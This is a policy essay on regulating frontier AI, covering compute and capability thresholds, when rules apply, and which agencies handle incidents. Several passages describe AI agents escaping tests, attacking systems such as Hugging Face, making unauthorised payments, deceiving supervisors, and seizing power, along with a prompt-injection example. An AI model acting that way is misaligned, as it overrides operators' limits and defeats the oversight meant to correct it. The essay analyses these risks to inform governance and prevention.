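| **US executive order of 2023** | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
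| **Executive Order 14409** | A classified level of cyber ability | Signed in June 2026; voluntary for developers |

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with those of California and New York.

California bases its threshold on both compute and company size. Under the legal definition given by the California Department of Technology, a "large frontier developer" must have had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Legislators first proposed $100 million, but raised it to address opponents' concerns. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the department conducts an annual review and can only recommend changes.

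The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The exact figure therefore matters less, provided officials notice which models below it should be designated.

President Biden's 2023 order required companies to tell the government about models above its compute thresholds. Its biological threshold is the clearest example of one designed for a mass-casualty risk. A model trained only on DNA or protein sequences might become dangerous with far less compute than a general model, because most of a general model's training is on subjects unrelated to pathogens. Training a biological model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which is just over the order's biological threshold but less than an eight-hundredth of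 its general one.

People worried about AI takeover would have little use for that lower threshold. A model that only predicts protein sequences can't write code, deceive an engineer or run a company, so it adds almost nothing to the risk of losing control of AI unless a more general system uses it as a tool.

The biological threshold was still crude. It would treat a model of crop proteins the same as a model of human viruses, and because a training run would cost $140,000, many of the developers covered would be university laboratories. A rule based on the contents of the training data would be more precise, and AISI has found that removing dangerous material from such data can work. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and California, New York and the EU have no separate biological threshold.

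### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about 15 months (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years). An ability that first took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 10<sup>25</sup> after 15 months and less than 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two years, well below even the EU's threshold. If efficiency only tripled each year, the tenfold fall would take about 25 months, still quick compared with the time legislatures need to amend a law.

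A fixed threshold also covers more models as companies buy more chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

The same compute threshold can therefore be too low to exclude ordinary models that use a lot of compute inefficiently and too high to include capable models that use less. Raising it would reduce paperwork but exempt more of the efficient models from oversight.

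In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that many used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, so the figure is not low because Anthropic left out a stage that California counts.

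Under SB 53, a Claude model trained with less compute than the threshold isn't a frontier model, however capable it is, so Anthropic would not have to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks when releasing it. The company is still covered if it has trained even one model above the threshold, which it may well have done. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more compute. But a smaller company that matched this efficiency might never cross the threshold. New York's law has the same gap because it uses the same threshold.

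Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. Regulators therefore can't safely rely on outsiders' estimates and need the developer's own records or a way to inspect its computers. If outsiders have also overestimated the compute behind other companies' models, the forecast of 103 to 306 models may be too high.

The obvious fix is to lower the American threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>, as Anthropic's draft federal bill does. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the technology investor David Sacks thinks the bill would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups. At the illustrative prices above, $14 million is within reach of a well-funded start-up, and the cost will fall as chips improve. Exempting companies with low revenue, as California does for its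 heaviest duties, would answer much of his objection. But it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, which is hard to justify if one such model could cause a pandemic.

Some legislators have proposed thresholds based on spending instead. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A spending threshold adjusts automatically as chips get cheaper, because the same money buys more operations. It doesn't adjust for better training methods, so efficient models would still fall below it.

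A training threshold also doesn't count the compute used to run a model, although AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that this affects what AI agents can do. A model could be trained with less compute than the threshold and still become dangerous later if a user pays to run it for longer.

Falling compute requirements cause a different problem for people who fear takeover and want countries to agree on limits, because such an agreement would depend on finding secret projects. A 90-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs about 32,000 of the chips in the earlier example, but one of 10<sup>25</sup> needs only about 3,200 and would be much easier to hide. BackslashN fears that computers too small for inspectors to monitor may soon be enough for dangerous AI, if they aren't already. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, which nobody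 has established.

### A secret threshold for hacking

The Trump administration chose a capability threshold. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.

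Developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets that description. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government also helps choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen their defences. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing or permits.

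Setting the threshold by score on a hacking benchmark avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, which can miss a small, efficient model that hacks very well and include a huge one that hacks badly. By keeping the benchmark's questions secret, the agency can also keep them out of developers' training data and avoid revealing which attacks it considers most dangerous.

But because the benchmark is secret, outsiders can't check it for errors, such as missing an important kind of attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The federation proposes that research centres with security clearances, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while federal agencies still make the final decision. It also wants NIST to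 publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which the order doesn't provide.

The proposal is sensible because cleared assessors could test the benchmark independently without publishing it. They would add time and cost, though the centres already have secure buildings and have worked with the agencies. Because the centres depend on federal contracts, they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government.

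Developers can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major companies refuse, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's role in benchmarking, but if a company doesn't cooperate, the agency might not get its model until the public does.

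Companies may still face more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) said the order had "mandatory implications". The Congressional Research Service adds that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. A company that saw this happen might prefer to cooperate early.

The 30-day review window suits tests of hacking better than tests of biology. AISI took four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on a cyber range, but Active Site's laboratory trial took eight weeks, not counting analysis. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The benchmark also measures only cyber ability, so a model that hacked poorly would fall below the threshold even if it gave expert help with pathogens or often deceived its operators.

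### When a rule should apply

A threshold determines which models a rule covers, but legislators also have to decide when the developer must comply. Later in a model's development, officials know more about it but can prevent less harm.

| When the rule applies | What officials can know | What they can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | Planned compute, predicted performance and the abilities of earlier models | Theft or escape of the new model, and any harm it could do |
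| **Before internal use** | Results of early tests | Harm by agents working inside the company |
| **Before release** | Results of full tests | Misuse by the public |
| **After release** | Incidents and how people use the model | Further misuse, unless people have downloaded the model |

Misuse mostly calls for controls on release and access. A developer can give a model to hospitals and banks before the general public, check the identity of users who want help with risky subjects, or withdraw access after an incident. Executive Order 14409 follows this approach.

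The risk of AI takeover calls for controls before release, just as it calls for earlier testing. Companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves. 机器之心 describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered any of the three. SB 53's reporting duty does cover internal use, but only for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

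Officials concerned with misuse also have reason to care about security before release, because thieves could steal a model during training and use it for an attack.

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model illustrates both concerns. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would wait at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Better security makes a model's weights harder for thieves to steal and for the model to copy elsewhere. Better alignment matters more for loss of control.

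Anthropic had no new model to test, so it justified the delay by judging its own readiness instead. Governments could similarly bar companies from starting a large training run until their security meets a certain standard. They could still use compute to decide which runs are large enough for the rule to apply.

How much the six-week pretraining pause achieves is disputed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project in which the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. The modellers think they have slightly underestimated the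 effect, and a delay can still be worthwhile if the company uses it to fix its security.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, also proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that anyone can yet measure the risks well enough to avoid contested judgements.

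Amodei also proposes a rule that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The rule would apply when AI starts to build its own successors, which is the point that most worries people who fear a takeover. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping to 14 days throughout would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the longer period by about two months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. Even so, the experiment could show whether a company can keep such a rule while its competitors carry on.

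A waiting period does little against misuse by the public, because a company could observe it in full and then sell the model to terrorists as soon as it ended.

### Thresholds for slowing development

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a threshold based on *pretraining loss*, another number that developers can predict before they finish training. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss is better. Researchers often express it as *perplexity*. A perplexity of eight means that, on average, the model is as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Under his proposal, each company would commit not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough.

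Loss is a better basis for a threshold than compute because it reflects better training methods as well as more chips. If a company needed only a sixth as much compute to reach the same loss, a loss threshold would still cover a model that a compute threshold might miss. Kaplan welcomes the idea and agrees that loss can predict a model's strength, but he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to hack a network or work as agents because one had much more reinforcement learning.

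A model's loss also doesn't show what the model would do with its abilities. A threshold based on loss fits the takeover framing mainly because it gives people time to improve their control over AI in general. An official looking for biological risk would learn more from testing the model on virology.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limits on companies instead of models, capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, while 51 per cent goes to serving customers. A company couldn't avoid the cap by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones, since all the work counts towards the total, but it could mislabel its research. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method of checking is not robust enough, though they think additional auditing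 could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

### Does each framing need its own threshold?

Anthropic's draft bill suggests that a single trigger for government action could serve both the mass-casualty and existential framings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if there is a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm on the scale used in SB 53. The harm could come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

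The word "imminent" makes this trigger easier to apply to weapons risks than to loss of control. If testers showed that a model gives a novice working instructions for a weapon, a court could easily see the danger as imminent. A model that sometimes deceives its supervisors might be several steps from causing 50 casualties, and by the time the danger was imminent, people might no longer be able to stop it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) also reports that the bill concerns a model's release or use. Six weeks later, Amodei's essay went further by including training.

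A shared compute threshold works better as a first filter. Both groups of officials want to know who is training the most capable general models, and a developer can report this once. But they would probably choose different thresholds if each group set its own. AI systems would need a wide range of abilities to take over, so officials worried only about takeover could concentrate on the few most advanced models. Those worried about terrorists would also care about older and smaller models, which are cheaper to run and easier to download. The existential framing could therefore lead to a higher compute threshold, even though it concerns the worse outcome.

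The case for a separate compute threshold is strongest in biology. A specialised model might help someone develop a pathogen with a thousandth of the compute of a general model, and a regulator would be overwhelmed if it had to oversee every general model at that level. Hacking doesn't need a separate threshold, because officials focused on mass casualties and those focused on existential risk worry about the same skill. A regulator could use one cyber benchmark for both, then require stronger safeguards against misuse before a model is released and stronger containment before it is used internally.

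The more severe the possible harm, the earlier these requirements should begin. Suppose the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every five months, a little slower than the pace AISI's directors reported, and a company needs six months to build adequate protections. The company would have to start when its models could complete tasks about 43 per cent as long as those officials considered dangerous. An official who feared a permanent loss of control would want a wider margin, because nobody could add the protections afterwards.

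Oversight aimed at loss of control also needs a trigger based on how much AI contributes to building more capable AI, which neither compute nor a cyber benchmark measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this and how well people oversee AI agents. The company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. A law could require extra monitoring once that share passed a certain level. But Anthropic based its estimate on ratings from its own models, so a regulator that used the estimate would be relying on the judgement of the systems it was trying to keep under human control.

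## Dividing the work among institutions

Some institution has to apply the thresholds, read companies' reports, and respond when an AI system does harm. Health ministries, police forces and cyber agencies already do this kind of work for epidemics and hacking. None of them is the obvious agency to handle an AI takeover, so governments have to either assign that job to existing agencies or create a new one. Their choice depends largely on whether a country could recover from a takeover, because much of an emergency agency's work is useful only if recovery is possible.

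### Resilience or prevention

A government can make a disaster less likely or limit the harm afterwards. If an epidemic causes 10,000 expected deaths a year, as in the earlier illustration, halving the chance of an epidemic saves 5,000 lives a year, and so does a vaccination programme that halves the death toll. Officials can fund whichever is cheaper and apply what they learn to the next epidemic. If AI systems permanently took control, no agency could limit the damage afterwards or apply the lessons, so only making a takeover less likely would help.

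In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risks. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that AI's effects are too hard to predict for governments to rely on forecasts or expect to prevent every harm, so policymakers should prepare to adapt quickly.

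Phishing is one of their examples. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so they would put the main defences in email filters and other systems that the criminal has to get past. These defences work whichever model the criminal uses, which is a considerable advantage when anyone can download a model only months behind the best ones and remove its safeguards.

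Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI. They think such measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. For example, restricting advanced AI to a few companies would make everyone depend on them, so a failure at one could do far more damage.

Resilience works only if somebody is left to adapt. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom objected to trial and error because nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it has happened. An email filter that misses one message in a thousand is good, but a safeguard against takeover with the same failure rate could be worthless if thousands of AI agents tested it every day.

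*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. It argues that their policy conclusions may still be correct, because a country facing unusually powerful AI has even more reason not to slow its own defences. People can therefore support resilience without agreeing that AI is a normal technology.

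The dispute also matters less in practice than it first appears, because a takeover would probably take several steps, and responding to an escape by AI agents is one way to prevent it. Suppose that over the next decade there is a 10 per cent chance that AI agents escape and spread through outside networks and, if they do, a 5 per cent chance that responders fail to stop them in time. These invented numbers give a 0.5 per cent chance of a takeover by this route. Better security that halves the chance of an escape would lower it to 0.25 per cent, as would better emergency planning that halves the chance that responders fail.

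The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends comprehensive emergency protocols for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. In Britain, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre have started working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Officials expect that a major incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

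Emergency planning for AI has a limit that it doesn't have for epidemics. As AI systems get better at hiding and at breaking into computers, including the responders' own, the 5 per cent failure rate will rise. If it reached 50 per cent, the chance of a takeover in the example would rise tenfold, to 5 per cent, and developers would have to make escapes ten times rarer to offset the increase. A government therefore has to depend more on preventing escapes as AI becomes more capable, and nobody knows at what point a response would stop working.

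### More work for existing agencies

Most work on mass-casualty risks extends what health, intelligence and cyber agencies already do. On 30 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about software that lets AI agents carry out cyber-attacks. Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that CISA found attackers who use this software rely on the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as before, but attack more organisations and do so faster. The FBI publicised its own six-step programme for protecting critical infrastructure the next day, and neither agency had to theorise about an AI system's goals to do this.

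Britain is using AI for defence as well. In two pilots, frontier models helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems, and the Cabinet Office is extending the programme. The October Budget's National Cyber Shield will pay for more cyber defence, and the government plans to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. Spending on cyber defence helps against both criminals and runaway agents.

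For biology, Britain is creating the AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as an independent non-profit that will use frontier AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The lab will work with the government's health security, animal health and defence science agencies, and with the medicines regulator to prepare for health emergencies.

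The lab's two initial aims, earlier detection and faster vaccines, are forms of resilience. They would limit an outbreak whether it came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an animal market, so the lab would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. But it offers little protection against an AI takeover that doesn't involve a pathogen.

The lab will also depend heavily on AI companies. OpenAI will provide computing power, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic will provide credits, access and technical support. This arrangement is sensible for developing vaccines but would be awkward for an institute that has to decide whether those companies' models are dangerous. Britain avoids some of the conflict by leaving model testing to AISI.

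Governments can also try to stop a biological attack at a point that AI companies don't control. Someone with perfect instructions for making a virus may still have to buy synthetic DNA. Sellers can screen each order by comparing the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House recommended requiring every institution that receives federal research money to buy from companies that screen, which would use government funding to pressure sellers across the market to do so.

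Buyers can evade screening by splitting an order among several companies, and a company that doesn't screen can attract the customers that others turn away. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them, although updates to the software fixed most of the problem. Screening needs constant maintenance, and a government can improve it after each failure as long as the failure isn't too large.

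### Acting before any harm

Officials worried about loss of control need three things that a health or cyber agency rarely has: access to models that companies haven't released, the power to stop work on them, and agreement with other countries.

Secure access to AI models is hard to arrange. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo, proposes a much larger version of America's testing centre. Some of its tests would need a model's full weights, so the government would have to keep a copy on its own computers. The memo estimates that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, far fewer than the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its 2024 models. But the computers would have to withstand attacks by hostile states, and according to the memo, existing data centres and AI laboratories aren't secure enough. Giving the government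 access to guard against loss of control would therefore create another copy that could be stolen and misused.

For now, British and American officials mostly leave the power to stop work with the companies. Guidance that CISA, the NSA and CAISSI published in October 2026 encourages developers to write policies on when to shut down a model or test. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also want senior executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart projects, after hearing about the risks. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers that month, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Executives might well follow this advice, but they know that competitors may carry on. Narayan's advice also covers only releasing a model, not training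 one or using it inside the company.

International agreement matters more for an AI takeover than for an epidemic. Pathogens cross borders, but a country can still protect many of its people with vaccines and border controls. Regulating its own companies well would not protect a country from a takeover that began elsewhere.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails for it:

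- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail is about control and the last is mostly about misuse. The middle two would help with both, because a government that doesn't know what a model can do is poorly prepared to deal with terrorists or a runaway agent. None of the four gives anyone the power to stop a company from training a model. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and those standards could be stricter. Burnham has also phoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks, which suggests that much still depends on persuasion.

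China and the United States have started more modestly. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could be useful well before anyone agrees on limits. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect a deliberate attack. US officials could tell them that nobody had ordered it and help them stop the agents. But the Chinese officials would still have to believe this, and a government that had ordered an attack would have every reason to make the same claim.

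### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA gives officials a way to describe such cases. It separates control incidents, in which AI agents break their operator's rules without being told to, from cybersecurity incidents, which endanger information or a computer system without lawful authority, or break the law or security policies. The agencies identify a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its information, so one event can be both.

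Applied to some examples, the definitions give roughly these results.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| **A criminal tells an AI agent to break into a hospital** | No | Yes |
| **Hidden text on a web page tricks a company's agent into leaking data** | No, because an attacker gave the instruction | Yes |
| **OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face** | Yes | Yes |
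| **An agent makes large payments that nobody authorised** | Yes | Not necessarily |
| **An agent tries to leave a test, but a filter stops it** | Probably a near-miss | Possibly |

The definitions are useful because different people have to act after each kind of incident. In the hospital case, police can look for the criminal. After the Hugging Face attack, there was no criminal to find, and the developer had to work out why its agents had behaved as they did and whether other copies would do the same.

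The victim usually can't tell at first whether anyone gave the agent instructions. A hospital's technicians would see stolen passwords and strange network traffic in both cases, and it could take them weeks to find out. If the government had separate offices for the two kinds of incident, the hospital wouldn't know which to call. A single office that took all reports and passed them on would avoid that, even if separate teams then investigated.

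The agencies nevertheless build heavily on existing cybersecurity practice. They set out ten practices, from preparation to reporting, and link many of them to NIST's standard cybersecurity framework. In the last three, they ask companies to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government, and share information publicly. All ten are voluntary, including those on reporting.

The agencies also ask companies to set their own criteria for scoring the severity of incidents, and leave a common scale for future work. Until one exists, two companies could give the same escape very different scores. The agencies don't entirely agree on what counts as a control incident either. The NSA (2026) press release describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, while the joint guidance includes actions that affect nobody outside the company.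 A firm that relied on the press release might therefore not report a harmless escape, the kind of event that officials worried about takeover most need to hear about.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) takes an even broader view. The May workshop, which drew more than 400 people, covered attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. In November, NIST still listed the division of responsibilities among AI developers, deployers and users as needing further work.

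*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a stricter system. AI providers would define in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurred. The agency would act to contain the incident, and the providers would strengthen their defences afterwards. The paper models its proposal on American rules for civil aviation, nuclear power and hazardous biological research.

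These precedents fit recoverable accidents best. Aviation has become very safe partly because investigators examine each crash, and most crashes kill no more than a few hundred people. For an AI takeover, the useful part of the aviation model is its attention to near-misses. Britain is considering how to identify and report AI near-misses. The Cabinet Office also says it will explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from the risk of losing control of AI, but ministers haven't yet said what the changes would require.

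### Who can make a company act

An agency can understand a risk well and still lack the power to deal with it. The main bodies overseeing AI differ greatly in what they can demand.

| Body | How it learns about a model | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **AISI** | Companies give it access voluntarily | It has no legal power to insist |
| **CAISSI** | Voluntary agreements with companies | It has no legal power to insist |
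| **EU AI Office** | Companies must document models and report serious incidents; officials can demand information and test models | The Commission can fine the company or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| **California** | Companies must report certain incidents and summarise their risk assessments | The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty |
| **Auditors under the White House Accord** | Companies hire them | They report to a committee of the company's board |

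The EU has by far the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, it can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, but its reporting deadlines are tight. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

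Fines work differently under the two framings. A company that expects to pay for a recoverable disaster has a reason to prevent it. No regulator could collect a fine after an AI takeover, so a penalty can only help if it applies earlier, for instance when a company hides an incident or skips an assessment. The Commission's power to withdraw a model is more relevant to takeover risk, but the AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it might never apply to a model that an American company kept for its own researchers.

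AISI has no such powers, yet it often learns more about unreleased models than a regulator that relies on the documents companies submit. Companies give it access partly because its tests are useful to them and it can't punish them for the results. If Parliament gave AISI the power to fine them, they might become more guarded. But because access is voluntary, a company can withdraw it, and is most likely to do so when a test has gone badly, which is when the public most needs the result.

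CAISSI's closeness to the White House is also a problem. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear the administration could change or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money. At the time, the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. It has since released draft guidance on measuring uplift.

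The Federation of American Scientists' memo also proposes that the centre's director advise the president directly and have the right to call emergency meetings of senior security officials. An official who found signs of a runaway AI system would need to reach the president quickly. The memo would put this role in law and have the government's auditors review the centre after three years. An informal arrangement would give the White House the same access to the centre but would not protect the centre.

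The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, relies on companies to supervise themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of supervision. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Independent board members oversee the process and make sure the company fixes the problems found.

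The Accord covers both misuse and loss of control, and it applies during training, earlier than Executive Order 14409 does. Its weakness is enforcement. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text leaves room for future laws. Two weeks later, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

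In early December, the White House announced that the six companies would have internal teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). It set a deadline of 31 January for minimum standards for the internal controls, so the companies must choose their auditors a month before the deadline for deciding what the auditors should check.

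It also isn't clear who is qualified to do the auditing. Critics quoted by Johnson say that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too much on a small group of little-known organisations such as METR, and ask why they don't use established cybersecurity firms. A cybersecurity firm would probably be better at finding the security hole an agent escaped through, but it might not know how to tell whether the agent would try again, which is METR's speciality. An auditor who covered both risks would need both kinds of expertise. And because the company being audited pays the auditor, it could be tempted to hire whichever firm asked easier questions.

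### When obedience helps an attacker

Separate agencies could work against each other, because some methods that reduce the risk of AI takeover may make AI more useful for an attack. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine this problem in *Misalignment or misuse?* for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as hypothetical AI that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task.

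Their argument starts from the usual case for alignment. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable AGI whose goals differed from its makers' would have a reason to take power from people. Aligning it, so that it tries to do what its designers or users want, removes that reason. But an aligned AGI would also reliably carry out its users' plans, including a plan to seize control of a country. People can't carry out such a plan with a system that ignores them, so large-scale misuse depends on alignment having at least partly worked.

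Both halves of the argument are open to objections. An AGI might find that the drawbacks of seizing power outweigh the benefits, or that a moderate amount of power is enough for its purposes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than people, and that some goals have no natural stopping point. They concede that this is speculative and would need extensive evidence. They also think some alignment methods could in principle avoid the dilemma by reducing the risk of takeover without increasing the risk of misuse, though many current methods plausibly do increase it.

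Companies already train models to refuse dangerous requests. This helps against terrorists because such a model obeys its developer over its user, but it doesn't stop the developer, or a government with power over the developer, from misusing the model.

Divided institutions would find the tradeoff hard to manage. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new training method lowers the yearly chance of a takeover from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent but raises the chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent. An agency responsible only for preventing takeover would approve the method, while one responsible only for preventing terrorism would reject it.

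A single agency could compare the two effects. If a takeover killed everyone in a country of 340 million, the method would save 340,000 expected lives a year and lose 2,000. It would save more lives than it lost as long as it lowered the chance of a takeover by more than about 0.0006 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, or even one many times larger, so the agency would have to rely on judgement, but at least the same people would be weighing both risks.

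### One body or several

The Federation of American Scientists' memo makes the practical case for a single institution. It proposes an enlarged centre that would test models for their usefulness in weapons and cyber-attacks as well as for deception and power-seeking, fund research on control, and warn the president in an emergency. Both kinds of testing need the same unreleased models, secure computers and scarce specialists. With a single centre, a developer would negotiate access only once, and the government would have fewer copies of the weights to guard. The memo also suggests that the White House study whether the centre should be able to demand documents after an incident, as American air-accident investigators can.

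Dividing the work among agencies can leave an important one out. On 5 October, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the government's latest AI security project. Yet CISA is the agency that warns hospitals and power companies about attacks, and later that month it helped write the guidance on control incidents.

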